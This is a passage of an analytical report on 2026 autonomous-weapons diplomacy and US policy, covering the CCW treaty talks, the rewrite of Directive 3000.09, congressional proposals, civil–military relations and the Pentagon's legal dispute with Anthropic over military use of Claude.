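By September 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the chair's draft, up from 42 a year before, according to Automated Decision Research. At a New York forum that month, ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to begin in November (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) notes that the proposal named no specific prohibitions. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

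The United States, Russia, India and Turkey wanted something closer to guidelines than binding rules, which Israel also opposed. A senior diplomat quoted in Le Poidevin (2026), *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, said the American position had hardened over six months. Washington formally approached at least six governments for support. Russia also argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and cited its own earlier paper, which said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

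China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2022 it proposed prohibiting only "unacceptable" systems, which it defined so narrowly that a weapon would count only if, among other things, it could not be switched off once started. No sensible commander would want such a weapon, so the ban would place almost no limits on China's military.

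Britain, France and Germany have taken positions between the two camps. France and Germany have supported a two-tier approach since 2022, in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. Britain long maintained that existing law was enough. In 2023 it joined the United States and several allies in proposing draft articles that mostly restated that law.

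On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted no. The total overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution asked for negotiations on "an instrument" without saying it must be binding. India and Turkey, which preferred guidelines, did not vote against it. The United States had supported the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and first voted against one in 2025.

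### What the diplomats cut in September

The experts finished their report on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s legal analysis, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is aptly subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, behind closed doors with UN cameras off, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, adds that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits and that several deleted provisions resembled ones in Directive 3000.09. A comparison with the 2023 directive largely confirms the resemblance.

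| Cut from the UN text | Closest requirement in the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Weapons must be predictable and reliable | Tests must give confidence that weapons work as anticipated, and AI must be reliable within defined uses |
| Explainability | Technology and data must be explainable to relevant personnel |
| Traceability | Staff must understand how an AI system works, with methods and data sources they can audit |
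| Ethical considerations in use | AI in weapons must follow the Pentagon's ethical principles |
| References to design and development | The rules cover design, development, testing and use |
| People must review targets that AI identifies before an attack | No general equivalent |

On most of these points, American diplomats refused to endorse internationally what their own defence ministry already required. They may have had reasons other than hypocrisy. The Pentagon can waive its senior review in an emergency and can rewrite the whole directive, as President Trump had ordered it to do in June. Even a non-binding UN text could become the basis for a treaty that allows neither. The United States may also have doubted that rivals would comply. But these are reasons to keep a rule at home instead of agreeing to it abroad, which is what critics mean when they say national policies replace international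 norms.

The report still treated human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations, despite its gaps.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee in November, proposed a compromise before the review conference opened. Under it, states would negotiate for 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, and finish a draft protocol by the end of those talks. A clear majority supported his proposal early in the week.

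Procedure took up much of the time. Russia wanted to confine observers, chiefly the European Union, to one speaking slot at the end of the day, which would be cut off if any member thought they were being political. The United States, Britain and Panama objected to these conditions (Løvold, *Russian bid to sideline the EU* (2026)). So Russia and the United States, the two main opponents of a binding treaty, did not act together on everything.

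Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the majority making one concession after another on the final night. The majority gave up "protocol" for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, it offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which would no longer guarantee a treaty. Russia still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

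The conference ended on 21 November with the two-year mandate, and the experts will meet in March and August 2027. They will recommend whether the result should be binding, but the CCW's members will decide that by consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but admitted that the glass might be half empty (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The Guardian described the talks as having collapsed, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

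### Soldiers and defence ministries in the talks

Very little of this is direct evidence about officers. The United States and Russia each brought about ten legal experts to the September session, nearly double the number many other countries brought. This explains how they could revise a text so quickly, but not how many of the experts worked for a defence ministry or served in the military. Pentagon lawyers have sat on the American delegation for years, so the Pentagon could shape its position directly. The General Staff, the foreign ministry or the president's office could have been responsible for a missing instruction from Moscow.

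Civilians set the directive's standard, though it looks like a rule made by officers. The office of the under secretary for policy, a civilian post, drafted the 2023 version, and Kathleen Hicks, the civilian deputy secretary, approved it. The directive also gives officers duties, including the vice chairman's vote and the chairman's task of writing joint doctrine.

Some people with military experience wanted more than their governments' delegations did, or at least more than the CCW could deliver. Christopher Musa, Nigeria's defence minister and a retired general who had led its armed forces, called in September for "effective rules that preserve meaningful human control". After the November conference, some former military officials suggested that states consider a process outside the present UN framework, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots'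 by 2028* (2026). As with landmines, retired officers may speak more freely than serving ones, and the views of a few individuals are weak evidence of opinion in the ranks.

### Groundwork or substitute?

People who see national policies as groundwork can point to the blinding laser ban, which the CCW adopted the month after the Pentagon renounced such lasers. The United States lost little by making its promise law because it had already given up the weapon. The landmine ban also grew out of decades of weaker agreements. On autonomous weapons, the directive supplied a workable definition years before diplomats had one, and under the declaration 58 governments accepted legal reviews, testing and the ability to switch a system off. Governments can sign a voluntary text and go on demanding a treaty, as Austria, Belgium and Ireland have done.

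Critics can also quote a published policy. The Post's comparison of the cut provisions with the directive was embarrassing only because the Pentagon had written its rules down. If American officials feel obliged to explain the difference, that would be a small sign of the kind of norm Finnemore and Sikkink describe.

The laser precedent has a serious weakness, though. Perry's policy prohibited the use of a weapon and came with a promise to support negotiations, whereas Directive 3000.09 prohibits no weapon, and American delegates have cited national reviews and existing law while arguing against new agreements. This record and the September session both support the view that such policies forestall law. According to practice-based accounts like Bode's, a vague policy also gives armed forces time to normalize low standards of control while talks continue.

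To prove that the directive prevented a treaty, critics would have to show that the United States would otherwise have accepted one. That is doubtful, because the 2023 directive was in force both when the United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution and when it voted against later ones under a new administration. A government that does not want a treaty can evidently refuse one with or without a voluntary text to offer instead. Russia blocked the November mandate without having joined the American declaration, while Israel joined the declaration and still opposed binding rules.

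The directive therefore probably had a limited effect. It gave negotiators some of their vocabulary and gave an administration that already opposed a treaty a respectable alternative to cite. It did not commit any later administration to either course.

### What to look for in 2027

The March and August sessions will test this fairly directly, because supporters of a treaty will probably try to restore the provisions cut from the experts' report. If the United States accepts language on reliability or traceability like that in its 2023 directive, that will be the best evidence so far that the directive lays the groundwork for an international norm. If it keeps such requirements for its own forces but again removes them from the UN text, the directive will look more like a substitute for one. The test would be less clear if the Pentagon had meanwhile dropped those requirements for its own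 forces.

The treatment of human targets could matter even more. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renews the case for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The directive already makes a similar distinction, since its exemptions for autonomous weapons apply only to attacks on equipment. A ban would go much further than a senior review, but navies could still use automatic defences against missiles. Armed forces might find that easier to accept than a general requirement of meaningful control, though they would still have to decide whether attacking a truck with a driver counts as targeting a person.

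Delegations could also reveal more about what their soldiers want. An air defence officer could tell the experts how many seconds a crew needs to recognize an airliner and call off an attack, which would help the experts write a rule crews can follow. If officers attend mainly to request exemptions for particular systems, or if only lawyers attend, it will be harder to argue that military participation is improving the text.

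Treaty supporters have to decide how long to wait before starting negotiations outside the CCW. Belgium warned before the November conference that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW, and the head of the Norwegian Red Cross has urged Norway to prepare a parallel process modelled on the mine ban. Supporters could start one after the August session if the word "prohibitions" is still missing, or wait until the mandate runs out in 2028. Russia and the United States could not veto a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, but neither would have to join it, and both would go on building the weapons.

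## Who loosens the limits, officers or their civilian superiors?

Pressure against limits on weapons has come from both officers and their civilian superiors. Campaigners for limits on autonomous weapons often picture politicians restraining generals, and some earlier cases fit. In 1945 General Marshall wanted to use gas and President Truman refused. In 1969 the civilian defence secretary decided to keep only defensive research on biological weapons, but the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep more. In the United States in 2026, the pressure to rewrite the rules on autonomous weapons came from the president and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and most of the public resistance came from other civilians, in Congress.

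### The memorandum of 5 June

President Trump signed NSPM-11, an instruction on AI to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, on 5 June 2026. It replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) groups its policy under four headings. Under "adoption", agencies must take up AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Under "adaptation", they should build on commercial and open-source systems from a range of suppliers. "Assurance" covers testing and reliability, and requires agencies to make sure no company can disable or substantially change a system troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. "Accountability" leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping AI within the law.

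Only one sentence deals with Directive 3000.09, giving the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and requiring a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. The update should be consistent with the four headings and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Trump did not specify whether the senior reviews of autonomous weapons should become stricter or looser.

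The memorandum is much clearer about control over the AI system than about control over force. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and it orders research on the subject. It has no comparable standard for the decision to attack. It defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which implies that people give the orders. But this doesn't mean a person must decide on each attack, since a commander who releases a drone to hunt radars in a valley for six hours has also given an order.

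Outsiders disagree about whether the memorandum loosens limits on AI. The privacy group EPIC titled its commentary *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). In CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, rejects the label of deregulation. He thinks the memorandum's purpose is to manage the government's dependence on AI that it did not build. Both readings have support in the text, and which one proves right depends mostly on which barriers the Pentagon decides are unnecessary.

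The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No revised directive seems to have appeared by early December, so outsiders can still judge only the 2023 version. Some of the new policy may stay secret, because Trump ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, due by the same date.

In June a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that the military keeps a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", that the directive maintains this, and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But the 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The official may have described the rule wrongly, or may have been describing what forces do in practice, which would be reassuring. If forces already do this, the Pentagon could easily write it into the new text.

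### How a rewrite could loosen the rules

A new directive could change the human role without changing the weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that some weapons can already find and attack targets alone, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. For example, the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can recognize and track targets by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on each target. A commander permitted to skip that step could do so the same day.

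Definitions matter just as much, because the Pentagon could loosen the limit by interpreting one broadly, without deleting any safeguard. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a scout aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones may now search the area for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, the drones do much of the selecting. The present text does not settle whether those tanks still count as the specific group that the officer chose. If the Pentagon decided that they do, the swarm would remain semi-autonomous and would need no senior review.

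CSIS wants the Pentagon to widen a different definition by treating the whole kill chain, meaning all the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring much more software under the directive.

The list of reviewers will be good evidence of who is loosening which limits. If civilians removed the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the only officer on the list, they would weaken the limit by taking power away from an officer.

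Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to put reliability first in its weapons. He is relying on officers to show restraint if their superiors do not. He still wants Congress to write into law the central role of people in decisions about force.

### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth told an audience at the Quantico Marine base that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Each service would also set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth had already begun to centralize the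 work by ordering that a single portfolio manager oversee both offensive and defensive uncrewed systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*).

Other civilians had proposed such a command before Hegseth did. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee recommended one for robotics and autonomous systems, and it used the same bill to try to tighten the rules on using them.

The timetable for the new command comes from an internal memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon plans to consult Congress by the end of December, send the president its choice of commander by 7 January, and have the command operating in a basic form by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs a statute. If Congress does not pass one, according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available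 authorities as necessary". Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the project and report directly to Hegseth. The planning therefore does not go through the Joint Chiefs, although Hegseth told the team to work with the Joint Staff.

After Congress made the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service permanent, the service lobbied against the Geneva Protocol. The new command, which will have a four-star head, and the robotics career fields that the services will create under the memo could affect later negotiations in a similar way. Officers who build their careers there will have good reason to defend autonomous weapons against a treaty, even if a later president wants one. Civilians would then have created the kind of military opposition that Posen and Snyder describe.

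The comparison is imperfect because the gas service depended on one weapon that much of the world wanted to ban, while many uncrewed systems only carry supplies or watch the enemy, and no treaty proposal would affect them. A command that has to fight with these machines will also want them to work. But the memo describes a mission to build cheap uncrewed forces quickly and win "the cost exchange", meaning to destroy expensive enemy equipment with cheaper weapons, and careful review takes time and money.

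### What the Senate committee wants

Congress sets much of US military policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The 2026 act requires the defence secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", with the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected length. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces the text. The requirement will still apply under the new directive, but it could become less useful. If the new directive exempts a kind of weapon from review altogether, that weapon will need no waiver and Congress will receive no notice.

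The Senate committee went much further on 10 June, when it finished its bill for 2027. Most of the language came from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, who had introduced their own bill two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted their language. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, attributes the activity to growing unease over the administration's AI policies, including Hegseth's January demand that suppliers allow "any lawful use" of their models and the subsequent dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

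The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements for the equipment. An operator must be able to supervise the system, intervene and end its operation. The system must have a fail-safe that lets a person take manual control, give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and record the data and logic it used to select targets. The bill would also write the existing senior review into law, so a defence secretary could not abolish it by rewriting a directive. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

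These record-keeping rules would reduce the information advantage that Feaver describes. In the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya, outsiders had no log to check. Records of near misses would be especially useful, because an attack that an operator stops in time leaves no wreckage or victims for a journalist to find.

The committee also wanted the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Liang notes that the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A legal duty to test will achieve little if the office no longer has the staff to carry it out.

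The bill would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Guidance under Biden's memorandum had also kept a person in the loop for such decisions, but Trump rescinded it along with the memorandum. The ban would not cover the choice of nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had tried to cover in a separate bill. A president might therefore decide on a launch personally while relying on a target list that software produced.

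The committee does not oppose autonomous weapons; its members urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS also observes that the bill does not specify what human judgement would involve. The bill's detailed requirements cover what the machine must allow much more than what the person must do. For example, the crew of a ship's automatic gun could have only four seconds to decide, even with a screen, an off switch and a complete log.

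### The House version and the December text

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill late on 4 June, the night before Trump signed NSPM-11, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The bill would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate's bill, but it leaves most of the details to the Pentagon and would give officers few new duties.

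The House committee went further in one respect, wanting the directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". Planning mistakes can kill people even when the crew handles the weapon carefully. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces hit a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date.

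*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's text was still the committee's. The latest text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December, when it was not yet law. It appears to be a compromise between the two chambers, because it provides for a joint explanatory statement, which negotiators normally write once they have settled their differences. Its titles on procurement and research include standards for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, but no heading in those titles matches the Senate committee's framework. This is only weak evidence that negotiators dropped the framework, since Congress put the 2026 rule on waivers in a much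 later part of that year's act.

### An argument from the safety of troops

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat who fought in Iraq as a Marine, objected to the rewrite on military grounds. In a letter to Hegseth of 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to autonomous weapons killing American troops, allied soldiers or civilians in host countries. American forces depend on those countries for bases and for permission to cross their airspace, which a host government might withdraw after a bad accident. An enemy could therefore try to cause such an accident by deceiving a weapon that the Pentagon had not tested thoroughly.

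He asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon had studied this danger and whether it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He wanted answers by 26 June. The week after he sent the letter, NOTUS reported that he had not heard back.

The friendly fire incidents that Bode studied are good evidence for the first part of Gallego's argument. His claim that an enemy could provoke an accident is plausible, but he gave no example of anyone trying it. Its value depends on how easily an enemy can deceive a particular weapon, which thorough testing would reveal.

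Supporters of speed can also argue that it protects American troops. If an enemy's drones arrive faster than people can respond, a slow review could leave soldiers without a defence. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy may be out of date in six months and that the United States has to be able to respond to what its adversaries bring to battle. He and Gallego disagree about which risk to troops is greater, and the Pentagon holds the testing data that might help settle the question.

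Gallego's safety argument would also lose force as the weapons improved. A weapon that rarely hits the wrong target could pass every test he asks for, even if no person decided on each attack. He also told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill, and therefore easier to go to war, an argument that applies even to accurate weapons.

### Where the officers stand

Serving officers seem to have said little in public about the rewrite. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 suggests that demand comes from below, describing faster adoption as a response to "surging demand". Some commanders do want the weapons. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, then in charge of US forces in the Pacific, spoke of turning the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. But a commander who wants thousands of drones may also want them properly tested first. Colonel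 Bell, for example, accepts autonomous weapons in the paper but calls for tighter rules on their use.

Former service members are on both sides. Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, wrote one of the bills that the Senate committee drew on. He and Tom Cotton, a Republican and former Army officer, also wrote a section requiring the Pentagon to study whether AI erodes "essential warfighter skills". Hegseth and West served too. Military experience alone does not predict a person's position, just as it did not among the retired generals who disagreed over landmines. Party explains more of the division in Congress, though not all of it.

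The surveys that Feaver and Gelpi used are too old to fill the gap, and they covered a different subject. A survey on autonomous weapons would have to measure officers' trust in the weapons separately from their willingness to obey. Researchers could describe the same weapon to different groups of officers, varying only how much a person supervises it, and ask whether they would use it. They could then ask whether the officers would follow a directive that allowed less supervision than they thought wise. Many officers who said they would not use the weapon might still say they would follow the directive.

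Officers' silence is also poor evidence of consent. They rarely criticize a president's policy while in uniform, and they may have had more reason than usual for caution in 2026. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) mentions lawmakers' frustration over dismissals of top military leaders, which some lawmakers considered politically motivated. It is equally possible that some officers privately asked for looser rules and were content to let civilians take the criticism.

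### When civilians want the norm relaxed

In Feaver's model, if the president wants faster use of autonomous weapons, an officer who speeds it up is "working" and one who quietly slows it down, even for good reasons, is "shirking". The model treats officers who resist the removal of a limit the same way as officers who resist a limit, although most writers on civil–military relations worry about the second group.

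The officer's choice depends on how much they value resisting and how much punishment they expect. Suppose a commander values keeping an extra human check at 3 points, and the punishment for defying a superior who wants it gone would be a loss of 10. If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 2, and the commander keeps the check. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, the expected loss is 5, and the commander gives it up. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate an awkward side effect of the Senate committee's record-keeping rules. A log that exposes careless commanders would also expose commanders who are more careful than the defence secretary wants.

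Officers can be more cautious than the directive requires without shirking, because it sets only a minimum and commanders routinely impose tighter restrictions for particular operations. An officer who requires approval for every shot breaks no rule unless a superior has ordered otherwise. A norm can therefore survive for some time after the official text has changed, in training courses, operating procedures and the habits of test engineers. How long it lasts depends on how closely civilians watch and what new recruits learn.

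Huntington and Feaver hold that officers must obey once their civilian superiors have decided. The best reason is that officers with the power to protect good limits could also block them. If the Joint Chiefs could keep a safeguard that an elected president wanted to remove, they could also have kept biological weapons after President Nixon gave them up. Officers must refuse a clearly unlawful order, such as one to attack civilians. But the directive is a policy that a president may relax without breaking the law, so an officer who thinks the new version unwise has no legal ground for refusing to apply it.

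The other answer is that officers protect the norm by speaking candidly before the decision is made. Feaver wants this as well, and the two duties are usually compatible. The vice chairman can vote against an untested weapon, a test officer can report that it failed, and a service chief can answer a senator's question truthfully. The chiefs could also support the change on conditions, as they did in 1963. This time they could ask for more money for testing and a full record of accidents. Those would be safeguards on the use of the weapon, whereas most of the 1963 safeguards protected the weapons programme.

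Officers' candid advice helps only if their superiors listen and do not punish them for it. Rumsfeld's close oversight deprived him of useful advice on Iraq, and dismissals can have the same effect even when they have nothing to do with AI. In Feaver's model, punishment makes officers work when they expect to be punished for shirking. If they expect to be punished for unwelcome advice, their safest course is to obey and say nothing. The defence secretary would then have a compliant force but learn less about which weapons fail.

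A norm that rests only on officers' professional habits is therefore weak when their superiors want to remove it. A statute protects it much better, because Congress is also one of the military's civilian superiors. If the Senate committee's rules became law, an officer who insisted on a working off switch would be obeying Congress, and a defence secretary who wanted to do without one would have to ask legislators to change the law.

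### China and Russia

Chinese officers answer to no second authority of this kind. The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party, and Xi Jinping heads both the party and the commission that commands the army. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi could presumably drop that commitment as easily as he made it. Few people know whether his generals proposed, accepted or disliked it. Since 2023 he has removed so many senior commanders that those who remain have little reason to object to his decisions.

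Russia may be closer to the usual picture of soldiers resisting limits, given the General Staff's control of military information. But it is unclear whether the generals caused Russia's refusal to accept negotiations in November 2026. Russian and Chinese officers publish articles on autonomous weapons, mostly in journals that their own institutions control. These articles are better evidence of what officers are allowed to say than of what the General Staff or the Chinese Communist Party's military commission is told in private.

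## Can rules made for weapons govern general-purpose AI models?

Military officers and their civilian superiors were the main parties to most of the arguments over gas, warheads and drones. Frontier AI also involves private companies, which build the models, know most about how they behave and sell them mostly to civilians. In 2026 the Pentagon and one of these companies, Anthropic, disagreed over who decides what a military may do with a model. Two federal courts then reached opposite results.

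### One model with many jobs

A landmine has one use, whereas a general-purpose model such as Anthropic's Claude has many. Civilian customers used Claude to write software and summarize documents while it also ran inside the Maven Smart System, a military platform built by the data company Palantir. Maven identified targets and ranked them by priority during the 2026 war with Iran, as McNamee reports in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Anthropic also let its military customers use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Scientific American notes that Claude can't fire a weapon. A rule on autonomous weapons would therefore miss most of this work, even though a model that ranks targets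 can affect who is killed.

Arms control has dealt with multi-purpose materials before. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose and in suitable quantities, so a waterworks can keep chlorine but an army can't put it in artillery shells. Inspectors also visit private chemical plants. A rule on AI could likewise depend on a model's purpose. But an inspector can compare the chlorine in a tank with what a waterworks needs, and there is no similar quantity to check for a model. The same copy can rank supply requests or military targets, and making another copy costs almost nothing.

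Models also change faster than weapons. A deployed Claude model stays fixed, but Anthropic improves on it by training a new model to replace it, and the Pentagon and its cloud companies test each replacement before use. A rule based on testing would require a new test for every version, and AI companies release several a year. Even a fixed model can take on a new role when connected to different software. If engineers let a model that describes drone footage send coordinates to a launcher, the model becomes part of a weapon.

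Officers have a smaller information advantage than Feaver describes when they use a commercial model, because the supplier holds some of the information. Anthropic knew how it had trained Claude but couldn't see what the military typed into it. The Pentagon could not fully explain how Claude reached its answers, although it knew what it was using the model for. Anyone checking compliance with a rule would need information from both.

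Some lessons from weapons also apply to general-purpose AI. Armed forces will defend a capability once their plans depend on it, and they will accept a limit more readily if it leaves that capability alone. But they may be attached to AI in general rather than to any one model. US forces had trained with landmines for half a century when campaigners asked them to stop using them, while the Pentagon replaced Claude within months. Counting made the nuclear treaties practical, but it is of little use for a model that anyone can copy.

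Companies have refused to help make weapons before. In 1997 Human Rights Watch persuaded 17 American firms, including Motorola, to stop supplying parts for anti-personnel mines. Their refusal drew attention to the campaign against mines, but it could not bind the government or other suppliers.

### From a contract term to a blacklist

Anthropic was at first a favoured supplier. Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...* (Vincent, 2026). In July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms already prohibited some military uses, and officials had not treated these restrictions as a security risk.

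That autumn the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff, and asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop all but its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, by which it meant weapons that attack without human intervention.

On 9 January 2026, in a memorandum on AI strategy, Defence Secretary Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services, telling the department to include "any lawful use" in each. The instruction appeared under a heading that rejected "Utopian Idealism" in favour of "Hard-Nosed Realism".

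The negotiations became harder after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

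Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that neither side disputed in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

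Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The first covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert sensitive military systems, and the second defines the risk more broadly.

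The two sides were still negotiating when Anthropic received notice of the designations on 4 March. That day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March, because Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington sole power to review designations under the 2018 law. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court. On 8 April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

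Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the company did not meet § 3252's definition of a risk. Michael had warned in a four-page memorandum of back doors and of Claude being disabled in the middle of an operation, but Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin set aside the designation under § 3252 and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

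On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever their intentions. He reasoned that even if Anthropic had no remote switch, it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", in a list beside words like "sabotage", implies deception, and that an openly stated contract restriction was not deceptive.

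The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Katsas's majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the definition in § 3252, because the 2018 law is broader. But the courts disagree about the government's motive. Lin thought it was punishing the company's speech, while the majority thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

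Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's other business.

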